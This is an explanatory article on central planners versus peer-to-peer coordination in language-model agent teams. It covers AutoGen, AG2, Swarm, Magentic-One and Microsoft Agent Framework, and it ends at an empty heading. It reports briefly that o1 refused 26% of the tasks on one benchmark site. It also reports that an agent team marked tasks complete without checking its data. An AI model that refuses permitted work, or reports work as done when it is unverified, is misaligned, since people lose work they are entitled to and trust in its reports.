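# Central planners and peer-to-peer coordination in multi-agent systems built on language models

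## What a planner decides and what peers decide

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages while working on one task. In recent systems, the agents run on large language models. One agent can act as a central planner, which many authors call an orchestrator. It splits the task, assigns the parts to other agents (its workers), checks their results and decides when to stop. Under peer-to-peer coordination, no agent is in charge, and the agents settle among themselves who does what. Teams with a planner are usually called "centralised" and teams of peers "decentralised", but each label covers several decisions, and a planner can make some of them while peers make the rest.

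A task from *AutoGen* (2023), by Wu, Bansal and colleagues, illustrates those decisions. The paper introduces Microsoft's open-source framework for building applications out of agents that exchange messages, and it includes a pilot study on twelve hand-written tasks. One task asks how much a person would have earned by buying 200 Apple shares at the lowest price of the last 30 days and selling them at the highest, with the result saved to a file. The profit is 200 × (high − low), so an invented low of $180 and high of $200 would give $4,000. But the request doesn't specify whether "price" means the closing price or the lowest trade of the day. And if the high came before the low, the trade would have been impossible. Some agent has to fetch the prices and some agent has to write the file, and it would help if some agent checked that the low came first.

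### Agents, tool calls and context windows

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text, so it cannot look up what Apple shares cost this month. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with its own instructions, its own message history and a set of tools, meaning functions that the program can run on the model's behalf. At each turn the program sends the instructions and the history to the model. The model's output is either an answer or a tool call, a short structured text that names a function and its arguments. The program runs the function, adds the result to the history and starts the next turn. Microsoft's *Swarm*, a page of the AutoGen documentation, has a worked case: the model's output names the function get_stock_data with the argument TSLA, Tesla's ticker symbol, and the program returns a price of 180.25 along with three other figures. (The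 function is a dummy, and returns the same figures for any company.)

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write this loop as three equations:

aₜ = π(hₜ)
oₜ = E(aₜ)
hₜ₊₁ = hₜ followed by (aₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the history at step t, π is the model's choice given that history, aₜ is the resulting tool call, E is the environment that the tools act on, and oₜ is the result that E returns. The history starts with only the task. In the share-price case, a₀ might be a request for thirty days of prices and o₀ the table of prices, and the model then chooses a₁ with both in its history.

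A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can take in at once. When the history outgrows this window, the program has to cut or summarise some of the text.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance. A script that always fetches prices, asks a model for the profit and saves the reply is a workflow. An agent could notice that two days of prices are missing and look for another source.

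### Why divide the work at all

One agent with a web search and a code interpreter could do the whole share-price task, so a team needs some justification. One is that agents can check each other's work. Wu and colleagues point out that chat models can take in feedback, so one agent can criticise another's work and the other can improve it. Their pilot team had four members: a user proxy that takes input from a human, an engineer that writes code and fixes bugs, a critic that only reviews the code for faults, and an executor that runs it.

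Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field, that as tasks grow, the skills they require start to conflict inside a single agent. One prompt then has to serve several purposes, and one context window has to hold material for all of them. Separate agents give each purpose its own specialised prompt and context window. A worker can read forty documents and send back one paragraph, so the other agents never carry the documents in their histories.

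Parallel work is perhaps the most intuitive reason, but the share-price task illustrates it worst, because no agent can compute the profit before the prices arrive, or save it before the calculation is done. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for teams of the company's coding agent, recommends teams where members can explore independently, for instance to test rival explanations of a bug. For sequential tasks, edits to the same file and work with many dependencies, it recommends a single session, or helpers that only report back to one.

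Every team, however, loses some detail when its agents communicate. Kim and colleagues observe that a single agent has access to the whole history at every step of reasoning, whereas a team has to compress what it knows into messages. Suppose the engineer reports "$4,000" to the critic and leaves out the dates of the low and the high. The critic can check the multiplication, but it cannot discover that the trade was impossible.

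### Four decisions under one label

Kim and colleagues separate communication, the passing of messages, from coordination, the direction of what agents do. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) go further in *Beyond Frameworks* and ask "who speaks, when, to whom, and with what context?" They vary whether an instructor agent governs the discussion, which agents take part in each round, how the agents address each other and how much of the past discussion the agents see. They also add a rule for ending the discussion. To compare planners with peers on these points, it is enough to ask who splits the task, who chooses the next agent, who accepts a result and stops the run, and who sees which messages.

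A planner that splits the task writes out the parts and may revise them as results come in. Peers split the task as they work, and an agent that receives a request does it, divides it further or passes it on. No plan determines whether the engineer in the share-price team writes one script for everything or leaves the file to another agent.

A planner, the agent that has just acted, or a rule the developer wrote beforehand can determine which agent acts next, or idle workers can pick up open tasks themselves. Wang and colleagues note that an instructor agent can enforce a fixed speaking order, or the developer can specify one for a group of equals. So an observer who sees an engineer, executor and critic act in turn cannot tell from the order whether any agent is in charge.

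Acceptance is the last step, and it determines whether a wrong answer leaves the system. In the centralised designs of Wang and colleagues, the instructor compares the discussion with set criteria and either continues it or picks the final decision. Their decentralised groups stop when the agents' answers agree, and take a majority vote if the agents have not agreed within a maximum number of rounds. If two agents both overlook the dates, they will agree on the wrong answer, $4,000, and stop.

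Each agent might read the full log of the last round, keep its own summary of the discussion, or receive the instructor's summary. Reid and colleagues observe that a central orchestrator's workers generally do not see the full task. A worker assigned to "find the lowest Apple price in the last 30 days" cannot know that the order of the dates will matter.

A system can centralize some of these decisions and not others. The Swarm documentation includes an example stock-research team with a planner, a financial analyst, a news analyst and a writer. The planner splits the research and ends it. The latest handoff, an agent's decision to pass control of the task to another agent, determines who acts next. All four agents read a single message history. Swarm's mechanism lets agents make local decisions instead of relying on a central orchestrator, as Microsoft describes it, but in this team the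 developer has allowed the two analysts and the writer to hand off only to the planner, so in practice the planner picks every worker. If the developer also let the news analyst hand off to the writer, the analyst would make part of that choice, and the planner would still split the work and end it.

Anthropic's agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default, mix central and peer decisions differently. A lead session creates the tasks and combines the results. The lead can assign a task to a particular teammate, but a teammate that has finished its work can also claim the next open task whose dependencies are complete. Teammates have separate context windows and message each other directly. A teammate told to plan before it acts sends its plan to the lead for approval, but the software approves the plan on arrival without any review by the lead, so the lead only appears to control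 which plans are accepted.

In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead treat the two designs as the ends of one scale, a number d between 0 and 1 for how much decision authority the system delegates. At d = 0, a team with a planner receives the whole request, and at d = 1, a network of peers receives it. In between, a coordinator splits the request into pieces and randomly assigns each one to the planner's team or the peers. Up to d = 0.5, the pieces are small and each goes to the peers with probability 2d. Above 0.5, the pieces are larger and the probability is 2d − 1.

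The scale lets an experimenter change the organisation while holding the model and the agents fixed, which is an advantage over comparing two finished products. However, it does not move smoothly from planner to peers. At d = 0.5 every small piece goes to the peers, and just above 0.5 almost every larger piece goes to the planner's team. The first split also stays central at every setting between the ends. The index combines two decisions, how large the pieces are and who handles them, by varying one after the other along a single scale.

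### Five shapes

Diagrams of agent teams usually show which agents can message which others. Kim and colleagues define five arrangements this way, and most systems resemble one of them.

The simplest arrangement is a single agent with no links. In the next simplest, several independent agents work on the task, each linked only to a collector that gathers their outputs. In the version of Kim and colleagues, the collector only joins the outputs, without comparing them or taking a vote. If three agents computed the share profit and one made a mistake, the result would contain $4,000 twice and $3,650 once.

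In a star, the planner has a link to each worker, and the workers have no links to each other. Whatever the engineer finds reaches the critic only if the planner passes it on. An all-to-all team links every pair of agents, so n agents have n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 6 for a team of four and 45 for a team of ten. The hybrid keeps the star and adds a limited number of direct links between workers, so the engineer can ask the executor about an error message without going through the planner.

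The shapes also differ in how many steps the agents can take. Suppose each agent can take up to k steps of its loop per round. A single agent then takes at most k steps, and n independent agents take at most nk. The limit is about rnk for a star that runs for r rounds, plus the planner's own model calls. It is dnk for an all-to-all debate of d rounds (unrelated to the d in Peng and colleagues' scale), and about (r + p)nk for a hybrid with p extra rounds of peer messages. With ten steps, four workers, three rounds (r = d = 3) and one peer round, the limits are 10, 40, 120, 120 and 160 steps, not counting the planner's calls. A team often stops before reaching its limit.

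Links alone don't settle all four questions. Kim and colleagues therefore specify a separate orchestration policy, which covers how the system combines outputs, whether the planner may override a worker, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when the run ends. Other classifications mix links with policy. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on software for diagnosing agent systems, lists hierarchical, centralised and decentralised systems, and a fourth type with a shared message pool. A shared pool determines only who sees which messages. The Swarm stock team has both a planner and a common history, so it fits two of these types.

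### What to measure

Whether a planner or a group of peers works better depends on what the developer wants from the team, and five criteria recur in arguments about the choice.

| Criterion | Question | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | Can a developer add, replace or test one agent without touching the others? | Count the prompts and lines of code that have to change |
| Tool integration | Does the right agent call the right tool? | Share of tool calls with a suitable tool, valid arguments and no error |
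| Reliability | How often does a run fail, and do errors spread? | Repeat each task; count failures and runs that never stop; compute error amplification |
| Success | Does the team solve the task? | Share of tasks solved, next to the single-agent baseline |
| Cost | What does an answer consume? | Tokens (the word fragments that models process), model calls, time, coordination overhead |

The single-agent baseline is the score of one agent with the same task, tools and budget as the team. Without it, a team may look good only because it used more computation. Kim and colleagues match the budgets by capping the total number of steps, so the single agent gets more rounds of reasoning to make up for the team's parallel work. Success also needs a strict definition. For example, a run of the share-price task that prints $4,000 on the screen but never writes the file has failed.

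Coordination overhead is the number of extra reasoning turns a team uses, as a percentage of the single agent's turns. If one agent needs 10 turns and a team needs 32, the overhead is 220%. Kim and colleagues also measure efficiency, which is the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to a single agent. A team that solves 80% of its tasks with 3.2 times the turns has an efficiency of 0.25, while a single agent that solves 70% has one of 0.7.

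Kim and colleagues use the name "error amplification" for two quantities. The task-level version is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. If a team fails on 36 tasks in 100 and a single agent fails on 30, the value is 1.2. A value below 1 means that the team removes more errors than it adds. The trace-level version uses the tokens in the record of a run to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. It gives much larger numbers for the same systems, so figures for error amplification are comparable only if they use the same version.

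## How AutoGen decides which agent acts next

AutoGen's versions differ most in how they choose the next agent. Since 2023, its developers have assigned that choice to a fixed rule, a model call, the agent that has just spoken, or a planner. The project began inside FLAML, an open-source library for automated machine learning. Chi Wang, one of Wu's co-authors, says it moved to a separate code repository in October 2023.

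### Two agents and an automatic reply

The basic unit of the 2023 design is what Wu and colleagues call a conversable agent, a component with a role that exchanges messages with other such components and keeps its own record of those messages. It can use a language model, tools, human input, or a mixture of these. This definition is wider than the usual one because it includes components with no language model.

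AutoGen comes with two ready-made conversable agents. The assistant runs on a language model, and its default instructions tell it to write code and correct it when it fails. The user proxy takes input from the person who set the task, and can also run code or carry out function calls that the assistant proposes.

Both have the same three functions. The send function delivers a message to another agent, receive takes a message in, and generate_reply produces a response. AutoGen connects them by default with an automatic reply:

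```
when agent A receives a message from agent B:
    A adds the message to its history
    if a stop condition holds, the conversation ends
    otherwise A runs generate_reply and sends the result to B
```

B follows the same rule, so A's reply triggers another reply. The developer only has to send the opening message.

In the share-price task, the user proxy sends the request to the assistant, whose generate_reply function calls the model. The model writes a script that downloads the prices and computes the profit, and the assistant sends it to the user proxy. If the developer has switched on human input, the user proxy first asks the person for a comment. If there is no comment, the user proxy runs the script and returns its output, which may be an error message about a missing library. If the script needs fixing, the assistant sends a corrected version, and the cycle repeats. When the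 model judges that the work is done, it writes TERMINATE, which meets the stop condition.

English instructions and Python settings both steer an AutoGen conversation. The assistant's instructions specify when it should write TERMINATE, and a Python setting caps the number of automatic replies in case it never does. In another application, Wu and colleagues told an assistant to write "UPDATE CONTEXT" whenever the documents it had received lacked the answer, which made the user proxy fetch more. An agent's reply can therefore determine what the other agent does next, even when the order of turns is fixed.

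Wu and colleagues call the mechanism decentralised and stress that the conversation proceeds "without any extra control plane", that is, without a special module to control the flow. This is accurate for two agents but not very informative, since a reply can only go to the other agent. The standard pair also contains only one language model. In the notation of the previous section, the assistant's generate_reply is π, which turns the history into an action, and the user proxy's is E, which returns the result. The standard pair is therefore a single agent with a code-execution tool, implemented as two objects.

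Wu and colleagues gave AutoGen's built-in pair of agents 120 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The pair did better than GPT-4 alone, a multi-agent debate system and ChatGPT with a code interpreter. The result supports writing and running code in a loop, but it isn't evidence that several models working together do better than one.

With a third agent, a developer can write a custom reply function that makes one agent hold a side conversation with another before it answers. The developer can also give the model a function that messages another agent and let the model choose whether to use it. Neither method needs a manager, but either can produce a centralised team. In OptiGuide, a supply-chain application, one agent passes code between a writer and a safety checker and returns the final answer, so it does most of a central planner's job. AutoGen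 is decentralised in how it delivers replies, but the developer determines whether one agent is in charge.

### A manager that picks speakers

An automatic reply goes only to the sender. In a team of four, the engineer's answer to the critic would never reach the executor. AutoGen's group chat solves this with a manager, a component called GroupChatManager, which repeats three steps:

1. Select one participant to speak.
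2. Collect that participant's reply.
3. Broadcast the reply to all the other participants.

The GroupChat class can select the next agent in four ways, according to the documentation of AG2, a project that split off from AutoGen and kept this class. By default, the manager asks a language model to choose. It can also go through the participants in a fixed order, let a human pick each time, or call a function that the developer wrote. For the default method, the manager needs its own model configuration, and AG2 requires every agent in the chat to have a unique name so that selection and message routing work. The model chooses based on the conversation so far and a short description of each agent, so an agent with a vague description can be passed over. Wu and colleagues phrased the request to the model as a role-play after a small comparison with a plainer prompt.

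The four questions from the previous section separate the two patterns:

| Decision | Two-agent chat | Group chat with a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Who splits the task? | Nobody; the assistant picks its steps as it goes | Nobody by default; any participant may propose a split |
| Who chooses the next agent? | A fixed rule: the reply goes to the sender | The manager, through a model call, a rule or a human |
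| Who accepts the result and stops? | The assistant, with a stop word; a human; or a cap on replies | A participant, with a stop word; or a cap on rounds |
| Who sees which messages? | Both agents see everything they exchange | Every participant sees everything |

The manager decides who speaks next and delivers the messages, but it does not write a plan or assign tasks. Suppose the engineer reports a profit of $4,000 and the manager picks the critic. The critic receives the whole conversation and has to work out what to do from its own instructions. The conversation includes the dated price table, so the critic can notice that the high came before the low, but no agent is assigned to check this. If the manager picks the executor straight after the engineer, the team saves the wrong figure, and the manager does not review the answer before the chat ends.

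### What a shared transcript costs

Broadcasting preserves detail, but every agent has to read all of it. Suppose a group chat lasts 20 turns and each turn adds 300 tokens to the transcript. The agent that speaks first has no earlier turns to read, the next one reads 300 tokens, and the last one reads 19 × 300 = 5,700. Together the speakers read

300 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 300 × 190 = 57,000 tokens,

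although they have written only 6,000. A manager that chooses speakers with a model has to read the same transcript before each turn. That adds another 57,000 and brings the total to 114,000.

Over n turns of m tokens each, the speakers read m × n(n − 1)/2 tokens in total, and a model-based manager doubles this to m × n(n − 1). The total grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. With such a manager and turns of 300 tokens, a 40-turn chat comes to 468,000 tokens, about four times as many as a 20-turn chat. These figures leave out the task, the models' own instructions and the agents' descriptions, which the models also read. Providers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed, so the bill may rise more slowly than the token count.

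A single agent that wrote the same 20 messages would also read 57,000 tokens, since its history grows in the same way. With equal turns, the group chat's only extra reading is therefore the manager's half. A team can read less than a single agent only if its members keep separate histories. If four agents took five turns each and saw only their own messages, each would read 300 × (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 3,000 tokens, and the team 12,000, but someone would have to pass the prices on to the critic.

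Long tool results can affect token use more than the number of turns does. If an agent pastes a 10,000-token price table into the transcript at turn 5, the 15 later speakers all read it, and a model-based manager also reads it 15 times. The table adds 300,000 tokens, more than twice as many as the rest of the chat uses.

### The 2025 rewrite

AutoGen 0.4, released in January 2025, was a complete redesign. Microsoft admitted in its release announcement, *AutoGen v0.4*, that users had struggled with the old architecture, an inefficient programming interface, and limited means of debugging a run or intervening in it. In the new version, agents exchange asynchronous messages, so an agent need not hold up the whole program while it waits for an answer. The Core layer handles messages and events. AgentChat, built on Core, contains the ready-made agents and teams and is closest to the 2023 interface.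 A third layer, Extensions, connects AutoGen to model providers and other outside services.

AgentChat replaced the old GroupChat class with two teams. RoundRobinGroupChat follows a fixed order, while SelectorGroupChat uses a model to pick the next speaker based on the participants' names and descriptions and the conversation history. By default, the model may not pick the same agent twice in a row.

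An example in Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* adds a planner to this design. A planning agent, a web search agent and a data analyst have to find the Miami Heat's top scorer in the 2006–07 basketball season and the percentage change in his rebounds between the next two seasons. The planning agent writes four subtasks into the shared conversation, each with the name of an agent beside it. The selector then reads that text and picks speakers. Planning and picking speakers are separate model calls, so the selector could depart from the plan. Its prompt therefore asks the model to let the planner assign tasks before anyone else works.

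In the sample run, the search agent takes three turns, the analyst calculates that rebounds rose 85.98%, from 214 to 398, and the planning agent writes the answer and the word that ends the run. The agents read 2,598 tokens and wrote 459 over six model calls. The record of the run leaves out the tokens used by the calls that chose the speakers, and each of those prompts contains the conversation history, so adding up the recorded tokens would underestimate the cost.

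The developer can also override the selector with a function. Microsoft's example function picks the planning agent after every other agent's turn and lets the model choose only after the planner's turns. In a chat of 20 turns of 300 tokens, this cuts the manager's input from 57,000 tokens to 300 × (1 + 3 + … + 19) = 30,000, but the planner now takes half of the turns. The function routes turns through the planner, as in a star, though every agent still reads every message.

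Microsoft advises developers to keep the selector's prompt short, particularly for small models. If the prompt needs several conditions for each agent, Microsoft suggests using a custom function or dividing the work into smaller tasks for separate agents or teams.

The other ready-made teams are Swarm, GraphFlow and MagenticOneGroupChat, which has a planner with a ledger. In GraphFlow, the developer defines a directed graph of agents, and the edges determine which agents may follow which. An edge can carry a condition, such as the presence of the word "approve" in the last message. An agent with several incoming edges can wait for all its predecessors or start after any one of them. AutoGen rejects a graph that contains a loop with no conditional edge, because such a loop could never end. GraphFlow was still marked as experimental in Microsoft's reference for these classes, *autogen_agentchat.teams*.

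All of these teams, including Swarm, inherit from one base class that requires a group chat manager, so the lack of a control module, which Wu and colleagues emphasised in 2023, no longer distinguishes the peer-to-peer designs. Microsoft describes SelectorGroupChat's selector as "centralized" and Swarm's as "localized". The difference is that SelectorGroupChat's manager uses its own model to choose the next agent, while Swarm's manager follows the handoff that an agent has already made.

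### The AG2 fork

In November 2024, shortly before the rewrite, a group of AutoGen's original developers split off and continued the 2023 line under the name AG2. Microsoft acknowledged in *Clarification Regarding AutoGen Forks* that there was confusion over the forks and over access to AutoGen's Python packages, and reported that many of its team members could no longer take part in the project's Discord server. Microsoft also could no longer publish under the package name pyautogen, because the package's ownership had changed without its involvement. It moved to new package names for version 0.4. Tutorials from that period can therefore use the same class names for code that two different groups maintain.

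AG2 has since replaced the group chat manager as well. AG2's *Migration · Group Chat* introduces a hub that enforces turn order using a transition graph, a list of rules about who speaks after whom. In one example, a triage agent receives a user's request. If it calls a tool named escalate, the security reviewer speaks next and the conversation then ends. Otherwise, a general responder takes the request. The conversation is limited to ten turns in either case.

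The rules are stored as data for the whole conversation, whereas the older version attached handoffs to each agent separately. A developer can read the whole order of turns in one place, and the hub can restore it after a restart. AG2 also lets a developer give agents a summary instead of the full transcript, so they have less to read. The module was in beta when AG2 wrote this guide. The older AG2 code, including GroupChat and its manager, is now in maintenance mode, according to AG2's *Group chat*.

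### Microsoft Agent Framework

On October 1, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would combine AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, its other toolkit for building AI applications, into a product called Microsoft Agent Framework. Semantic Kernel contributed connections to business software, monitoring and long-term stability, and AutoGen contributed the coordination patterns. A release candidate followed in February 2026, and version 1.0 on April 3, according to *Microsoft Agent Framework* (Ayswarrya G, 2026). On July 8, Microsoft declared five of the coordination patterns stable in both Python and .NET, its own programming platform, in *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026).

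| Agent Framework pattern | What determines the next agent | Closest AutoGen 0.4 team |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | An order that the developer fixes | RoundRobinGroupChat, for a single pass |
| Concurrent | Nothing; all agents work at once | GraphFlow with parallel branches |
| Group chat | A rule or an agent that picks speakers | SelectorGroupChat |
| Handoff | The agent that has the task | Swarm |
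| Magentic | A manager agent that plans and assigns the work | MagenticOneGroupChat |

These patterns are built on workflows, which are graphs whose nodes are agents, ordinary functions or smaller workflows. Workflows resemble GraphFlow, but Microsoft points out that GraphFlow broadcasts each message to all agents and uses the edges only to determine who acts. A workflow sends messages along the edges, so each agent has to read only what its predecessors send it. In a chain of a researcher, a writer and an editor, for example, the writer can pass just the draft to the editor, without the researcher's notes.

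Group chat still broadcasts each reply to every participant. Microsoft places an "orchestrator" at the centre of a star. This orchestrator chooses speakers but does not plan, and Microsoft directs developers who need "complex dynamic planning" to Magentic. Each participant has its own session, and after every turn the orchestrator copies the reply into all the other sessions before choosing the next speaker. If the developer uses an agent as the orchestrator, that agent can also end the conversation when it judges that everyone has contributed, so it makes two of the four decisions, who speaks next and when to stop.

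The simplest orchestrators are short functions. They use no tokens, but they can fail in ways that a model probably would not. One of Microsoft's example functions converts the last message to lower case and then searches it for "I have finished", with a capital I. The search can never succeed, so the function always picks the researcher to speak next and never the writer. Another example ends the chat when the reviewer's message contains "approve", so "I cannot approve this slogan" would also end it. It takes a model or a person to judge whether the reviewer has accepted the work.

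### Support for AutoGen in late 2026

When Microsoft announced the merger, the maintainer Eric Zhu wrote in its *AutoGen Update* that AutoGen would continue to receive critical bug fixes and security patches but no significant new features. The repository for the framework, which Wu and colleagues introduced, now carries a stricter warning that rules out new features and enhancements, describes AutoGen as "community managed going forward" and directs new users to Agent Framework. A company with a product built on AutoGen would be unwise to count on Microsoft for fixes. Atlan, a data-software company, reports that Microsoft provides no maintenance at all for versions before 0.4.

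People are still interested in AutoGen. On September 18, 2026, Atlan counted 61,042 stars (users' bookmarks) on its GitHub page, against 13,574 for Microsoft's newer Agent Framework. Stars accumulate over the years, so they may not reflect current use. Microsoft has moved its work to Agent Framework, and *What's new in Microsoft Agent Framework* (Taylor, 2026) describes recent additions such as memory that lasts beyond the current conversation and recovery of interrupted work.

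An existing team may behave differently in the new framework, so moving it takes more than changing class names. AutoGen's assistant stops after one round of tool calls unless the developer raises the limit, whereas the new framework's agents keep calling tools until they have an answer. The three searches in the basketball example could fit into one turn there, with one speaker selection instead of three. The new agents also keep no history between runs unless the developer passes them a session, so a team that relied on AutoGen's assistants to keep the history of an earlier task would start the next one without it.

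## How a central planner runs a team

In an AutoGen group chat, the manager chooses who speaks, and no agent has to write a plan. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of five agents that Microsoft researchers built on AutoGen 0.4. The team does open-ended work with websites, files and code, such as finding last month's papers on AI safety and presenting them in slides. Its central planner, the Orchestrator, writes the plan, chooses which agent goes next and writes each worker's instruction.

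### Two ledgers and a stall count

The planner keeps two written records, or ledgers. It writes the task ledger before any worker acts and rewrites it only when the team gets stuck. The task ledger starts with a fact sheet in four parts: facts given in the request or verified by the team, facts to look up, facts to derive by calculation or reasoning, and educated guesses. The guesses let the planner use what its model remembers without presenting it as established, and a remembered figure may be the best answer the team has if time runs out.

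The planner then reads a description of each worker and adds a plan that lists steps in plain English, with a worker's name beside each one. Neither the planner nor the workers have to follow this plan exactly. The planner chooses each step by answering the five questions in the progress ledger: whether the request is fully satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get.

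If the team is going in circles or making no progress, the planner adds one to a stall count. In the 2024 experiments, a count of up to 2 let the team carry on. Above 2, the planner had to work out what had gone wrong, update the facts and revise the plan:

```
outer loop:
    write or update the task ledger (facts, guesses, plan)
    clear every agent's context and set the stall count to 0
    inner loop:
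        fill in the progress ledger
        if the request is satisfied, write the final answer and stop
        if the team is looping or not progressing, add 1 to the stall count
        if the stall count is above 2, return to the outer loop
        send the chosen worker its instruction
```

The run also ends when the team reaches a limit on attempts or time, and the planner then gives its best guess. Clearing the contexts frees the team from a bad approach, but the team loses any finding the planner has not copied into the ledger. In Microsoft Agent Framework, the developer can cap the number of rounds, stalls and resets. Microsoft caps them at 10, 3 and 2 in one example.

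### The workers and their tools

| Worker | Language model? | What it can do | Limits in the 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSurfer | Yes | Control a browser: search, open pages, click, type, scroll, summarise a page or answer questions about it | One action per request; no videos, hovering or dragging |
| FileSurfer | Yes | List folders and read PDFs, Office documents, images, audio and video | Cannot edit files or judge a document's layout |
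| Coder | Yes | Write and debug programs; analyse what other workers found | Writes a whole new program each time |
| ComputerTerminal | No | Run Python code and shell commands; install libraries | Cannot reach outside databases or services that need a key |

The planner has no browser or terminal. It chooses among four broad capabilities, and the worker it picks then chooses among a small set of actions. Fourney and colleagues think this is easier for a model than choosing among dozens of actions. They compare the planner to a technician giving telephone support, who knows what to do but cannot touch the customer's screen. Every click therefore takes a round of the planner's loop. The WebSurfer saves some rounds by answering a question about a whole page in one action, so the planner doesn't have to tell it to keep scrolling.

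Microsoft later made these parts available separately. According to *Magentic-One*, a guide in Microsoft's AutoGen documentation, the planner can direct any standard AgentChat agents, and developers can use the WebSurfer, FileSurfer and Coder in other teams.

### The share-price task with one failed step

Suppose the team receives the request about 200 Apple shares. The planner lists the number of shares, the 30-day period and the output file as given facts. It has to look up the daily prices and derive the low, the high and the profit. Its guess might be that Apple trades at around $190. The run could then go as follows:

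| Round | Progress ledger | Worker and instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing done yet | Coder: write a script that downloads the prices, computes the profit and saves it | A script |
| 2 | Progress | ComputerTerminal: run the script | Error: a library is missing |
| 3 | No progress; stall count rises to 1 | ComputerTerminal: install the library | Library installed |
| 4 | Progress | ComputerTerminal: run the script again | Low $180, high $200; file saved with $4,000 |
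| 5 | Request satisfied | None | The planner reports $4,000 |

A stall count of 1 is within the limit, so the team recovers without a new plan. Fourney and colleagues use the example of a missing library to explain why their testing tool, AutoGenBench, starts every task in a fresh software container. If teams shared a container, the first team tested would have to install the library, and later teams would look better because it was already there.

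A blocked website would be harder to get past. If the website supplying the prices blocked the script three rounds in a row, the count would reach 3. The planner would then record in the task ledger that the site blocks scripts, and the new plan might have the WebSurfer read the prices from a web page.

None of the five questions asks whether the low came before the high, so the $4,000 could still be wrong. The planner could plan to check the dates, but it could also see a saved file and decide that the request is satisfied. Fourney and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the logs of the team's runs and label what went wrong. The second most common label was for tasks that the team marked complete without properly checking the data. The most common was for unproductive actions that the agents kept repeating, which the stall count is supposed to catch. But the planner's own model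 decides whether the team has stalled, so if it mistakes repetition for progress, the count doesn't go up.

### The 2024 scores and the test of the ledgers

Fourney and colleagues tested the team on three benchmarks between August and October 2024. The questions in GAIA and AssistantBench require web searches and several steps of reasoning, while the tasks in WebArena use websites modeled on real kinds of site. One version of the team used only GPT-4o. The other used o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained for longer reasoning, for the Coder and the planner's outer loop.

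| 2024 results | GPT-4o only | GPT-4o and o1-preview | Best rival in October 2024 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, 300 test questions | 32.3% | 38.0% | 40.5% | 92% |
| AssistantBench, 181 test questions, with partial credit | 25.3% | 27.7% | 26.4% | Not reported |
| WebArena, 812 tasks | 32.8% | Not reported | 57.1% | 78.2% |

On GAIA and AssistantBench, the stronger version's scores were not statistically significantly different from those of the best rivals. On WebArena, two rivals were clearly better. The researchers left the o1 version out of the WebArena comparison because o1 refused 26% of the tasks on one of the sites. These scores are now well out of date, as the best system on GAIA had reached 80% by July 2025.

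To test whether the ledgers mattered, the researchers replaced the planner with AutoGen's group chat manager. Performance on GAIA's validation questions fell by 31% relative to the full team. Removing a single worker reduced performance by between 21% and 39%, although the remaining workers sometimes compensated. For instance, when the team had no way to run code, the FileSurfer read the program and predicted its output.

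The test shows that a planner helped this team, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the ledgers, because the replacement also lacked the plan, the loop detection and the written instructions to workers. The instructions alone might account for much of the difference. The researchers tested neither a peer-to-peer version nor a single agent with all the tools, so the results don't show whether using a team was worthwhile.

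They also suggest that the planner's fixed overhead is worthwhile on long tasks but a hindrance on short ones. The AssistantBench scores fit this explanation, because both versions beat the best rival on hard questions and lost to it on easy ones. The GAIA scores don't fit it, because the stronger version scored 54.8% against the best rival's 53.8% on the easiest level, but 22.9% against 26.5% on the hardest. The overhead per task was dozens of model calls, perhaps several dollars in fees, and tens of minutes of waiting.

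### Letting a person edit the plan

A bad plan is easier to fix before the workers start on it. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) adapts Magentic-One so that the user sees the plan first. Each step has a title, some details and the name of a worker. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and the team starts only when the user accepts the plan. In the share-price task, the user could specify closing prices and add that the low must come before the high.

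Once the work starts, the planner tracks which step the team is on. Each round, it checks whether that step is complete and whether the plan needs to change. The user must approve any new plan. The user is also a member of the team, so the planner can assign them a step, but it is instructed to try the other agents first.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this design with a second language model playing the user. On 162 validation questions from GAIA, the team, using GPT-4o, solved 30.3% by itself. It solved 42.6% when the simulated user was o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, and 51.9% when the user was GPT-4o with access to a human-written solution plan for each question. In that last setup, the team asked the user for help in only 10% of the tasks.

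The rise from 30.3% to 51.9% probably overstates what editing a plan achieves. The simulated user supplied the final answer whenever the team had none, which happened in 18% of the tasks, so some of the gain came from these answers. The simulated user also had a worked solution, which few real users have. But real users can interrupt at any time, while the simulated one could only review the plan and respond when asked.

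In a separate study with 12 people, participants often edited plans to add their own preferences, and many found that the team followed the plans faithfully. Some complained that the team ignored their changes, and most complained about the waiting. Five of the 12 said they would like to use the system frequently.

Approving plans also helps only if users keep checking them. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that displays a plan as a graph, with boxes for subtasks and arrows for the results passed between them. The 13 participants in the study checked intermediate results carefully at first, but as they tired they began to accept answers that merely looked plausible. A user who approves twenty plans a day may likewise not notice that one lacks a check on the dates.

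He and colleagues also measured how well a model repairs a plan. They damaged correct plans on purpose, described the fix in words and asked the model to apply it. On arithmetic tasks, plans the model rewrote in full led to the right answer 84% of the time. The figure was 54.5% when the model saw and rewrote only the faulty part, and 65.7% when it could also read the rest of the plan. Rewriting the full plan disturbed at most about 3% of the steps that were already right, for any type of repair. This supports Magentic-One's practice of revising the whole plan after a stall.

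Microsoft has since added plan review to the Magentic pattern in Agent Framework. The user can either approve the plan or send feedback that makes the manager write a new one.

### Running several teams at once

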